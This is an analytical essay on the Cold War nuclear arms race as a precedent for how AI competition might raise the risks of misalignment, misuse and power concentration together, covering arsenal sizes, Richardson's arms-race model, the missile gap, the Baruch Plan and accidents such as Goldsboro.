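# The Cold War nuclear arms race as a precedent for one rivalry raising several risks at once

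## The nuclear arms race in outline, and the claim made about it

The nuclear arms race was the competition in which the United States and the Soviet Union built up nuclear weapons, and the aircraft, missiles and submarines to carry them, largely in response to each other. It lasted from the end of the Second World War until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. It never led to a nuclear war, but it coincided with a long series of accidents and false alarms, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, and the growth of military and intelligence bodies that worked in secret and answered to few people outside. Judging whether the rivalry caused those things, and whether competition over artificial intelligence (AI) could have similar effects, first requires knowing what happened.

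### From the first bomb to the Soviet collapse

The United States built the first atomic bombs during World War II in the Manhattan Project, a secret program with British and Canadian participation. Engineers under General Leslie Groves built a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to enrich uranium (raise the share of the rare form that splits easily) and three reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the weapons.

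These were fission bombs, which draw their energy from splitting heavy atoms. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 or plutonium-239 atom, the nucleus can break apart, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which split further nuclei. If enough of the material is packed closely together, this chain reaction becomes an explosion in about a millionth of a second. Oppenheimer's group was certain that a uranium bomb would work if it fired one piece of uranium into another. The plutonium design, which used explosives to squeeze a metal core, might fizzle, so they tested it in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. American aircraft dropped one bomb of each type on Japan the following month. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* puts the dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki at between 110,000 and 210,000.

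For four years only the United States had the bomb, but its monopoly was weaker than it looked. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, a release from the 1990s, lists 13 weapons for 1947 and 170 for 1949. In 1946 the United States had proposed, in the Baruch Plan, to put all dangerous atomic activities under an international authority. The Soviet government rejected the plan and called for general nuclear disarmament, and neither proposal was adopted. Joseph Stalin had long known of the Manhattan Project from spies inside it. On August 29, 1949, years before American experts expected it, Soviet scientists exploded a bomb largely copied from the one dropped on Nagasaki.

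Both governments then turned to the hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear bomb. In this weapon, a fission explosion compresses and heats a second stage containing heavy forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse. Designers can make that stage larger with no obvious upper limit. The United States exploded the first such device on November 1, 1952, at Enewetak, a Pacific atoll. Vaynman and Williams (2005) credit both countries with hydrogen bombs by 1953 and describe these as roughly 1,000 times more powerful than fission weapons. But the Soviet device of August 1953, though small enough for an aircraft to carry, was not a true two-stage weapon, which came only in November 1955. The ratio of 1,000 fits only the largest devices, such as the American test Castle Bravo of 1954, which yielded 14.8 megatons when its designers had expected 5 (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons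 of TNT). Even so, the combined explosive power of the American stockpile grew from about 73 megatons in 1953 to more than 17,500 in 1957.

Bombers carried these weapons at first. They needed hours to reach their targets and could turn back on the way, while missiles arrived much sooner and could not turn back. The Soviet Union showed that its rockets could reach any point on Earth when it put the satellite Sputnik into orbit on October 4, 1957. By about 1960, both countries had long-range missiles on land and others that submarines could launch.

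In October 1962 an American spy plane found Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and American strategic forces went to their second-highest level of alert. On October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles. The United States removed its own missiles from Turkey soon afterwards and kept this secret for decades. Historians usually consider the Cuban missile crisis the closest the world has come to nuclear war. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year, 178 by Our World in Data's count. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground.

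At the time of the crisis the United States was far ahead. In 1964 it had about 2,400 launchers for long-range nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had fewer than 400. By 1974 the Soviet Union had slightly more, with 2,380 to the United States' 2,180. The first agreements to limit the arsenals came during this period of rough equality, or parity. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and a companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Neither agreement limited warheads, the explosive devices that missiles carry. Engineers on both sides had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, and the two countries added some 12,000 warheads over the next decade.

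The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended this calmer period. New missiles went into Europe in the early 1980s, and President Ronald Reagan proposed a missile defense based partly in space. Relations improved again after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow in 1985. A 1987 treaty abolished intermediate-range missiles, and in July 1991 the two governments signed START, the first treaty to cut long-range arsenals. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, leaving its weapons spread across several new states.

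### The size of the arsenals

The table gives warheads held in five years of the race, and below them the totals that each country built and tested.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,129 |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 39,197 |
| 1990 | 21,392 | 37,000 |
| Warheads built, 1945 to 2013 | more than 66,500 | about 55,000 (with Russia) |
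| Nuclear tests | 1,032 | 715 |

The American column is more reliable than the Soviet one. The American figures are official counts, from the Energy Department's 1990s release for 1950 and 1960 and from its *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) for the later years. Russia has published very little, so the Soviet figures are outside estimates. Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* lists 6,144 Soviet warheads for 1965 and 38,582 for 1985, both within 2 percent of the table.

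The estimates differ more for 1986, when the world total peaked. HumanProgress' *Nuclear Arsenals Dwindle* counts 40,159 Soviet warheads that year and 64,449 worldwide. Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian minister of atomic energy in the early 1990s, put the Soviet peak at 45,000. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count by the Federation of American Scientists, gives a world peak of about 70,300. Subtracting the official American figure of 23,317 and about a thousand for all other countries leaves some 46,000 for the Soviet Union, close to Mikhailov's number. The Soviet entries for 1985 and 1990 may therefore be several thousand too low. On any of these estimates, though, the Soviet stockpile overtook the American one in the second half of the 1970s.

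The American stockpile had already been shrinking since 1967, when it peaked at 31,255 warheads. Its total explosive power had peaked in 1960, at about 20,500 megatons. By 1985 the United States held more warheads than in 1960 but roughly a quarter of the megatonnage, because smaller weapons had replaced the giant bombs of the 1950s. For a study of accidents, theft and secrecy, the number of warheads is arguably a better measure than megatonnage, since somebody has to build, move, guard and control each one.

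Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013*, estimate that the two rivals built about 97 percent of the roughly 125,000 warheads ever made, and the seven other nuclear-armed countries built the rest. The steepest cuts came at the end of the Cold War, when the American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in 1990 to 10,979 in 1994. Kristensen and colleagues put the world total at about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, and note that the number available for military use is rising again.

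### Mutual deterrence and the security dilemma

Neither government needed tens of thousands of warheads to destroy the other's cities, but each wanted to be sure that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to make the attacker regret it. Submarines helped ensure this because an enemy could not find them all at once. Under mutual deterrence, each side can still destroy the other after being attacked, so neither gains by striking first. This depends on the weapons that would survive an attack, so a country with a huge arsenal can still feel insecure if it thinks the other side could destroy most of it before launch.

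That worry leads to the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, so the rival responds. For example, a government may build interceptors purely to protect its population. But its rival has to consider that the interceptors, though too few to stop a full attack, might be enough to stop the few missiles it had left after a first strike. The rival then builds more missiles to get past the interceptors, which gives the first government reason to want more of them. This can happen even if neither side intends aggression. The 1972 treaty's limits on defensive weapons make sense given this reasoning. How much of the actual build-up followed this logic, and how much came from politics inside each country, is disputed.

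Deterrence makes the arms race harder to judge. If fear of retaliation kept the two countries from fighting a third world war, their weapons also did some good, possibly a great deal. But deterrence works by influencing leaders who choose whether to attack, and it does much less to protect against accidents and false alarms, such as a bomb falling out of an aircraft or a radar showing missiles where there are none.

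### One rivalry, several harms

The claim is that this one rivalry made accidents, proliferation and unaccountable power all more likely. Fear of surprise attack gave each government a reason to keep many weapons ready to use at short notice, which created more chances for a mishap or a mistaken launch. Each government also had reasons to share technology with its allies, and its successes gave others something to copy or steal.

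Proliferation is the spread of weapons, or of the materials, technology and expertise to make them, to new holders. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964 and India in 1974, and Israel and South Africa built weapons without announcing it. The last part of the claim concerns government at home. Secrecy that kept information from the enemy also kept it from legislators, courts and voters, and the agencies holding it gained freedom of action that peacetime institutions seldom have.

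Under this claim, the rivalry is what risk analysts call a common cause, a single condition that raises the probability of several harms, so that they tend to occur together. A hard winter, for example, bursts water pipes and makes people fall on the ice. Neither harm causes the other, but a town with many burst pipes will probably also have many falls. Someone who estimates each harm separately and treats them as unrelated will therefore underestimate the chance of suffering several at once. A measure that eases the shared condition may reduce all of them, while a measure aimed at one harm might leave the rest unchanged or make them worse.

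The evidence has to show that accidents, proliferation and secrecy would each have been rarer or milder with less rivalry, not just that all three occurred during the Cold War. They might not have been, since France and India had their own reasons for wanting a bomb, and a single nuclear power with no rival would still have dropped one by accident occasionally. The rivalry may also have reduced some risks, for instance if an ally under American protection saw less need for its own weapons. The harms may also have affected each other directly, as when secrecy hid an accident from people who could have learned from it. That would still link them, but not in the same way as a common cause.

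The extension to AI pairs each nuclear harm with a danger that researchers and governments now discuss. Accidents correspond to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Proliferation corresponds to misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to cause serious harm. The reasoning is that the more people hold a dangerous capability, the more likely one of them is to use it. The secretive security establishment corresponds to power concentration, in which a small group gains control that others can no longer check. The proposed common cause is competition among AI developers and among states, above all the United States and China.

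Each pairing is a hypothesis, which the later sections on AI test against work from 2025 and 2026. None is exact, even at first glance. A faulty bomb does not pursue anything, so the methods that made bombs safer may offer little help with an AI system that competently pursues the wrong goal. Proliferation mostly gave weapons to governments, none of which has used one in war since 1945, while misuse is the harmful act itself and could come from a single person. The pairing for power concentration is inexact because the nuclear agencies belonged to states, and the American state had elections and a legislature that controlled the budget. Private companies build the leading AI systems, and the group that escapes control could be a company, a government or a combination of the two.

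## How rivalry drove the build-up

The rivalry can be a common cause of accidents, proliferation and secrecy only if it caused all or much of the build-up. The usual account is that it did, with each government arming because the other was. Critics of this action-reaction account point instead to pressure within each country from war planners, armed services, laboratories and contractors. Another difficulty for the account is that American officials twice raced against an opponent who was hardly racing.

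### Richardson's model

The mathematical version of the action-reaction account comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began work on it while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Let x and y be the armaments of two countries. Richardson proposed that they change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k is how strongly the first country reacts to its rival's arms, a is the burden of maintaining its own arms, and g is its standing grievance, which is negative if the country is content. For the second country, l, b and h mean the same.

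Suppose both countries have a reaction of 1, a burden of 2 and a grievance of 10, with time in years and arms in arbitrary units. Starting with no arms, each builds at a rate of 10 units a year. When each holds 5 units, the rate has dropped to 5 − 10 + 10 = 5, and at 10 units it reaches zero and the race settles. If both started with 20 units, the burden would outweigh the reaction and grievance combined, and both would disarm down to 10.

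If the first two numbers are swapped, so that the reaction is 2 and the burden 1, each country still begins by building 10 units a year. But the rate rises to 20 − 10 + 10 = 20 when each holds 10 units, and to 40 when each holds 30. Each has about 191 units after three years and about 1,474 after five.

The race settles if ab is greater than kl, meaning that the product of the two burdens exceeds the product of the two reactions. Grievance does not appear in this condition. In the runaway case, even if a contentment of −10 replaces the grievance of 10, two countries that hold 11 units each will still race, because 22 − 11 − 10 is more than zero. This example illustrates the security dilemma. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

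The condition also means that a runaway race requires each side to react to the other's arms. If the Soviet Union had ignored American arms, l would have been zero, and there could have been no spiral, however strongly the United States reacted to Soviet arms. Evidence that one government reacted is therefore not enough to show that a spiral occurred.

Richardson tested the model on the defense budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increases fit his line very well, but there were only four of them. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out a deeper problem: a military-industrial complex in each country can make spending grow exponentially on both sides, even if neither reacts to the other. He reports that surveys of later statistical work find limited evidence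 for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan came closest, but their pattern, which held from 1962 to 1997, seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

Total American and Soviet warhead counts fit the model poorly. The American total peaked in 1967 and fell by a quarter over the next two decades, while the Soviet total grew several times over. The model cannot produce this pattern with fixed coefficients, because the growing Soviet stockpile and the lighter burden of a smaller American one should both have pushed the American total up. Counting only warheads on long-range missiles gives a different result, since both countries were adding them during the 1970s. As Smith notes, the model does not specify what x and y measure, so a researcher who tries enough versions can probably find one that supports what they already believed.

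### Races against a misjudged rival

Governments react to what they believe about a rival's arms, and in two important cases American beliefs were badly wrong.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Franklin Roosevelt to support atomic research. German scientists had been the first to split uranium, and Szilard assumed that Hitler's government was ahead. But in June 1942 Germany decided against a full bomb program. Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* gives three reasons: the work would take three or four years, other arms production needed the materials and workers, and the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not rule out that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Zaidi and Dafoe's study of early attempts to govern the bomb, *International Control of Powerful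 Technology* (2021), also concludes that the German program did not get far.

The United States started its bomb project out of fear that Germany would build one first, and continued it after Germany surrendered, two months before the first test. Some 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition asking that the United States not use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender. Belfield suggests that the mistaken race with Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, but this is a guess, and Britain had started a concerted program before the United States did. The race explains why the Soviet rivalry began with one side already holding a tested weapon, but it cannot show that that rivalry produced the first bomb, because the opponent was Germany.

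The Cold War "missile gap" arose after the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a warhead between continents, in August 1957. Sputnik followed in October. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would deploy. The table draws on CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), an internal review of what went wrong with the estimates, and on later estimates.

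| Estimate made | Period it covered | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140 to 200 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Later reassessment | all first-generation ICBMs deployed | 4 |

Analysts thought the figure of 500 was possible for the Soviet Union and the 1960 figure was probable. The September estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), followed new intelligence, including the first firm identification of launch sites. The analysts concluded that around 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs and work on a better model. The later reassessment, also published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, gives four launchers at one site.

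According to the CIA review, the agency's analysts could not see into most of the areas where missiles might be, and reasoned that a lack of evidence did not prove a lack of missiles. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but military planners needed them. Soviet secrecy made the overestimate possible, and Khrushchev encouraged it by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The CIA's later *What was the Missile Gap?* adds that the gap compared two forecasts, planned American strength and expected Soviet strength.

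The highest forecast of Soviet missile numbers for mid-1961 also came from the Air Force, the service with the most to gain from a large missile threat. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a May 1961 memorandum, lists the forecasts made in 1960: 50 missiles from the Army and Navy, 150 from the CIA and 200 from the Air Force. The Air Force expected 700 by mid-1963, but in October 1963 analysts put the actual number of launchers at 105 to 120. The Air Force may have believed its figures, but they also served its interests.

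Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, had assumed the missile gap was real. In the memoir that Belfield quotes, he recalls learning in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs against about 40 American ones. The declassified estimate was 10 to 25 launchers, so he may have been remembering the later figure. He was most troubled that Soviet leaders could have built far more but had not. They had passed up their only chance to threaten the American bomber force with a disarming strike, which made it hard to keep assuming that they were preparing one.

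Belfield thinks the false alarm about Soviet missiles brought ICBMs forward by around five years, but that seems too strong because the United States had attempted its own test flight in June 1957, before the Soviet success. The alarm more plausibly affected how many missiles the country bought and how quickly. The build-up continued even after officials learned in 1961 that the United States was well ahead, and by 1967 it had deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs.

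American intelligence made a similar mistake about bombers in the mid-1950s, when it expected hundreds of long-range Soviet aircraft. By Belfield's count, the Soviet Union built only 93 M-4 jet bombers, while the American fleet grew to more than 2,500 bombers of all kinds. American officials also underestimated the Soviet Union at times. In the late 1940s, Zaidi and Dafoe write, many were so sure of their lead that they opposed a program to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

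Rivalry is still part of the explanation. Fear of a hostile state made the missile gap believable, and the Americans responded by building real weapons, to which the Soviet Union could then react. But these cases show that a measure of rivalry has to include what each side knows about the other's strength. A government can race hard against a weak opponent if secrecy hides the weakness, and better intelligence could have removed some of the pressure without any improvement in relations.

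### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the two governments had a chance, at least in principle, to avoid the competition. A committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear plants. The authority would spread these plants among several countries so that no single state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

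Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, made it tougher. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no country able to use its Security Council veto to protect them, and he left mining and refining to private companies. The plan would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing a ban on atomic weapons, under which states would destroy their existing ones within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Richardson's equations suggest that this could not have lasted, because destroying every bomb sets x and y to zero but leaves the rates of arming equal to g and h, so countries with a grievance begin building again. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission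 voted for Baruch's proposals and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, so its abstention in effect ended the plan.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Any order of steps favored one side. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to bargain with, the secrets of its atomic progress and of its uranium supplies, and that the plan required it to reveal both before the United States gave up anything comparable. Inspection was also a problem, because inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would have learned where to aim a preventive attack.

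Neither government wanted an agreement enough to overcome these obstacles. Many American officials saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe and expected to keep their monopoly for years. OSTI's *International Control*, part of the U.S. Energy Department's history of the Manhattan Project, reports that they considered no concessions on the plan's main design. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb program in August 1945. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's papers to show that Stalin followed the talks closely and approved a Soviet proposal for inspections in November 1946, but he does not take this as a sign that Stalin wanted a deal. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

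Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that more skillful diplomacy alone would have changed the outcome. They list more remote possibilities, including a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, a smaller conflict of interests in Europe and Asia, and equal military power on both sides. The first two would have meant less rivalry, but the third suggests that the American monopoly was a separate obstacle, since even two friendly but wary states would have struggled to agree on who should disarm first. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Still, the rivalry probably did as much harm by closing off the alternative to an arms race as it did later by giving each side new weapons to respond to.

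### Explanations from inside each country

The number of weapons is harder to trace to the rival. By 1960 the United States had nearly twelve warheads for every Soviet one. *The Origins of Overkill* (Rosenberg 1983), a history of American nuclear planning from 1945 to 1960, traces much of the American build-up to the planners themselves. Military staffs drew up lists of targets, worked out how many weapons it would take to destroy them, and presented that number as a requirement.

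The number of weapons planners require can grow even if nothing changes in the Soviet Union. Suppose each weapon has an even chance of destroying its target. Two weapons then give a 75 percent chance of success, and four give about 94 percent. A planner who raises the standard from 75 to 90 percent therefore doubles the requirement for a list of a thousand targets, from 2,000 weapons to 4,000. Better reconnaissance also raises the requirement, by adding targets to the list. The Soviet arsenal does matter to the extent that planners aim at its airfields and missile sites, but the list also includes factories, railways and command posts, which are targets whether or not the Soviet Union is building any bombs.

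The United States wanted nuclear weapons partly to counter Soviet conventional forces. In remarks published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, Rosenberg says that between 1945 and 1960 the West increasingly relied on nuclear weapons as the foundation of its defense against both conventional and nuclear forces. On this view, the rivalry would have led the United States to want a large nuclear arsenal even if the Soviet one had stayed small.

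Herbert York directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and then the Pentagon's research before criticizing the laboratories and contractors in *Race to Oblivion* (1970). He argued that the United States had often set the pace of the arms race because engineers and companies promoted what they could build and exaggerated the threats that would justify it. Missiles with several warheads fit this description. Their supporters had defended them largely as a way to get through Soviet missile defenses. The 1972 treaty kept those defenses very small, but the United States went on installing the extra warheads.

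The Soviet Union deployed its own first missile of this kind in 1974, according to Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), and was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. Some American analysts projected that it would have as many as 14,000 by the mid-1980s, but it never reached that number. The weapon owed much to American engineers, but once it existed, the two countries competed over it as they did over other weapons.

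Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist, criticized the spiral explanation from the opposite political direction. In 1974 he compared official American forecasts with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that after the missile gap the forecasts had usually been too low. Meanwhile, American spending on strategic forces had fallen after adjusting for inflation. A spiral of exaggerated fear should have produced high forecasts and rising budgets. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a hawkish American think tank, set out to update his work and concluded that the United States was never the main cause of an action-reaction race, and that American restraint sometimes preceded a Soviet build-up. For instance, Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported in the 1970s that the Soviet Union was testing four new land-based missiles while the United States had no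 new ICBM in development.

This evidence counts heavily against a runaway spiral in the 1960s and 1970s, and against the hope that if one side stops, the other will promptly stop too. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the two sides reacted to each other at all. In Richardson's equation, a country responds to the size of its rival's arsenal, even if that arsenal isn't growing. The Soviet Union was far behind in 1964, so it had reason to keep building while the American force stood still. Time's *Another Missile Gap* reported that American supporters of arms control saw the Soviet build-up as an attempt to reach parity. Low American forecasts could also help explain low American budgets, since a government that underestimates its rival has less to react to, but they don't explain why spending stayed low in the early 1970s, when Soviet parity was plain to see.

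### What the rivalry explains and what it licensed

The rivalry best explains the timing and direction of the main steps in the build-up. Stalin launched his crash program in August 1945, the month the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Soviet test of 1949 spurred the United States to develop the hydrogen bomb. The long Soviet effort to reach parity is hard to explain without an American lead to close. Rivalry also ruined whatever chance international control had in 1946.

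The rivalry explains the size of the arsenals less well. In the United States, generous targeting rules, competition among the armed services and the enthusiasm of weapons designers added warheads that were not a response to any particular Soviet decision. Congress and successive presidents would hardly have paid for these warheads without a Soviet enemy, but the rivalry did not determine how many were built. Different officials facing the same enemy might well have stopped at a fraction of the total. Less is known about how Soviet ministries and design bureaus pressed for weapons, so the relative influence of rivalry and internal pressure is more uncertain in the Soviet case.

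For the claim about a common cause, the distinction between rivalry and domestic choices matters mainly for remedies. If rivalry alone had determined the number of warheads, only better relations could have reduced the number that crews had to handle and guard. Because part of the build-up came from domestic choices, the United States could cut its stockpile after 1967, during the Cold War. The cuts were much faster when the rivalry ended, although the laboratories, the contractors and the Air Force all remained.

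## Weapons accidents and the conflict between readiness and safety

The danger from accidents depends on the state of the weapons as well as their number. If a bomb's nuclear material sits in a separate container, a crash or fire can set off its ordinary explosives but cannot cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the United States began building weapons without this separation and keeping some of them in the air around the clock, largely because commanders feared that a surprise attack would destroy their bombers on the ground.

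### Sealed pits and airborne alert

In early American bombs, the nuclear material came in a removable capsule. Crews carried it in a separate case and usually inserted it in flight, shortly before use. On March 11, 1958, a B-47 bomber accidentally dropped a bomb of this type near Florence, South Carolina. The bomb's conventional explosives blew a crater at least 60 feet wide, virtually destroyed a family's house and injured six people. A nuclear explosion was impossible because there was no capsule in the bomb or on the aircraft.

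A sealed-pit weapon has its nuclear material, the pit, permanently inside the explosives that compress it. Some reasons for adopting this design had little to do with the Soviet Union. In *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, Wolfgang (2012), an engineer at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that oversees the safety of American weapons, writes that sealed weapons exposed workers to less radiation, made the material easier to track and spared crews the tricky job of inserting it in mid-air. But Wolfgang adds that nobody could insert a capsule of nuclear material into a warhead during a missile's flight. Nuclear missiles therefore needed sealed pits, and a country that wanted its bombers ready to leave within minutes had good reason to prefer them too.

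The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents, includes a 1958 paper in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that part of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the long-range bombers, had to be on continual alert and fully armed. SAC kept some bombers on the ground ready to take off within 15 minutes and others in the air with nuclear weapons aboard, a practice called airborne alert. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reports that 50 to 70 B-52s were on airborne alert at times in the early 1960s, and that the share of bombers on ground alert rose from about a third to half by July 1961. The Soviet Union had few long-range missiles at the time and could hardly have carried out the missile attack that SAC was guarding against.

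Officials played down the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. The Joint Chiefs called it negligible, and a briefing officer told President Dwight Eisenhower in August 1958 that the probability "approaches zero". Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, pointed out that if the explosives in a sealed-pit weapon went off in a crash, they would scatter plutonium even without a nuclear explosion.

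Sandia's engineers were less confident than the generals. A Sandia survey completed in February 1959, apparently written by the physicist Carl Carlson, described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". Carlson argued that a weapon could not be both perfectly safe and useful to armed forces that wanted it ready at all times. He worried that an accidental explosion might look like the start of a war, and that it would lead the public to demand less readiness. He therefore wanted safer weapons partly to protect the alert forces that created much of the risk.

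*One in a Million, Given the Accident*, an essay by Weaver, another Sandia engineer, describes an early Pentagon attempt to set acceptable probabilities for accidental nuclear explosions. The analysts assumed that the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. They recommended a maximum yearly probability of one in 100,000 for an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion and one in 125 for an atomic bomb. A yearly risk of one in 125 adds up to nearly 8 percent over a decade.

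### Goldsboro

Shortly after midnight on January 24, 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs aboard. A tanker crew had noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing during refueling, and the pilot lost control while preparing to land. Five of the eight crew members survived.

A Mark 39 armed itself in stages as it fell. As it left the aircraft, rods slid out of the bomb and started a generator, which set off a low-voltage battery. Pressure switches closed, a parachute opened, and a timer ran down and connected a high-voltage battery. On impact, a crush switch sent the firing signal. The signal could reach the detonators only if the arm/safe switch inside the bomb was on "arm", and the crew controlled that switch from the cockpit with a 28-volt current.

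Safety pins held the rods in place until the crew pulled the pins out with a long cord. When the aircraft tore apart, it pulled the cords, removing the pins from both bombs. The table shows what investigators found, according to Sandia's *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (Bickelman 1961).

| | Bomb 1 | Bomb 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-voltage battery | fired | fired |
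| Parachute | opened | did not open |
| Timer | ran to the end | ran 12 to 15 seconds, until impact |
| High-voltage battery | fired | did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch | on "safe" | dial on "arm", but contacts never closed |
| Landing | upright, nose 18 inches into the soil | broke apart, some parts about 20 feet down |

Bomb 1 was the near miss. Bickelman credited its arm/safe switch with preventing the explosion, though he found that another safety switch, in the high-voltage circuit, was also on "safe". Bomb 2 was much further from exploding because its high-voltage battery had never fired. The impact had turned the dial of its arm/safe switch to "arm" and wrecked the parts behind it. This was still worrying because it showed that a crash could move the dial without any action by the crew.

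The popular version comes from the physicist Ralph Lapp. *Brush with Catastrophe?* quotes him as writing that five of six safety mechanisms had been set off and that a single switch prevented disaster. The 1961 report broadly supports his account of the switch in Bomb 1, but counts of the mechanisms differ. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, counted four, of which three had given way. Most of these devices worked as designed. A pressure switch or a timer is supposed to operate when a bomb falls from an aircraft, and it does so whether the crew released the bomb or the aircraft broke up. Several such devices in a row gave much less protection than their number suggests, because one event triggered them all.

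Accounts of Bomb 2 also conflict. According to a 1987 Sandia review quoted in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013), its explosives detonated on impact. People at the crash site thought so at first, because the bomb had made a crater nine feet across. After examining the parts they dug up, Bickelman concluded that nothing had detonated. His report is the better evidence, since he worked from the wreckage. Part of the bomb's second stage, containing uranium, is still in the ground.

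Some writers reject the idea that Bomb 1 nearly exploded. Maggelet (2013), in *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation*, objects that two crew members had to apply a specific current for a specific time before the arm/safe switch would turn. But Weaver notes that loose wires or a short circuit could also supply that current, and in a Sandia film that Wellerstein transcribes, the laboratory's engineers mention some 30 cases in which such switches had operated inadvertently. Estimating a probability for Goldsboro from those cases would require knowing how many switches were in service and for how long. A full-scale explosion of about 4 megatons was possible, but the phrase "one switch away" does not show how likely it was.

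Readiness and safety did not always conflict. In 1959, SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, had proposed removing the cords attached to the safety pins because he thought other arrangements would work better in operations. A program to remove the cords was already under way when the aircraft crashed.

### Palomares, Thule and Damascus

Two later accidents proved Strauss right about plutonium. On January 17, 1966, a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain, killing seven airmen. The explosives in two of the bomber's four bombs went off and spread plutonium over the area. American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States, and searchers did not recover the last bomb from the sea until April. On January 21, 1968, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. Fire destroyed all four of its bombs and contaminated the ice with plutonium.

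SAC kept a B-52 flying over Thule because it feared a surprise attack. The station's radar scanned for Soviet missiles, and if headquarters lost contact with the station, the crew could report whether an attack was the reason.

Strategic Air Command ended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash. The Pentagon later cited as reasons the accidents, the cost, and the arrival of intercontinental missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. The rivalry lasted another two decades, so the United States evidently did not need airborne alert to maintain deterrence, at least once it had those missiles.

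Missiles had their own hazards. In September 1980 a repairman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket, which fell about 70 feet, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. The fuel vapor exploded more than eight hours later and killed one man. Searchers found the warhead intact.

### How many accidents there were

The Pentagon's 1981 list of nuclear weapons accidents contains 32 from between 1950 and 1980. Its definition of an accident covers events such as an unauthorized launch, the burning or loss of a weapon, and radioactive contamination. The Air Force had released summaries of 26 of the accidents in 1977. A 1968 list included two events that the Pentagon later decided were not accidents. In one of them, a warhead fell eight feet aboard a ship.

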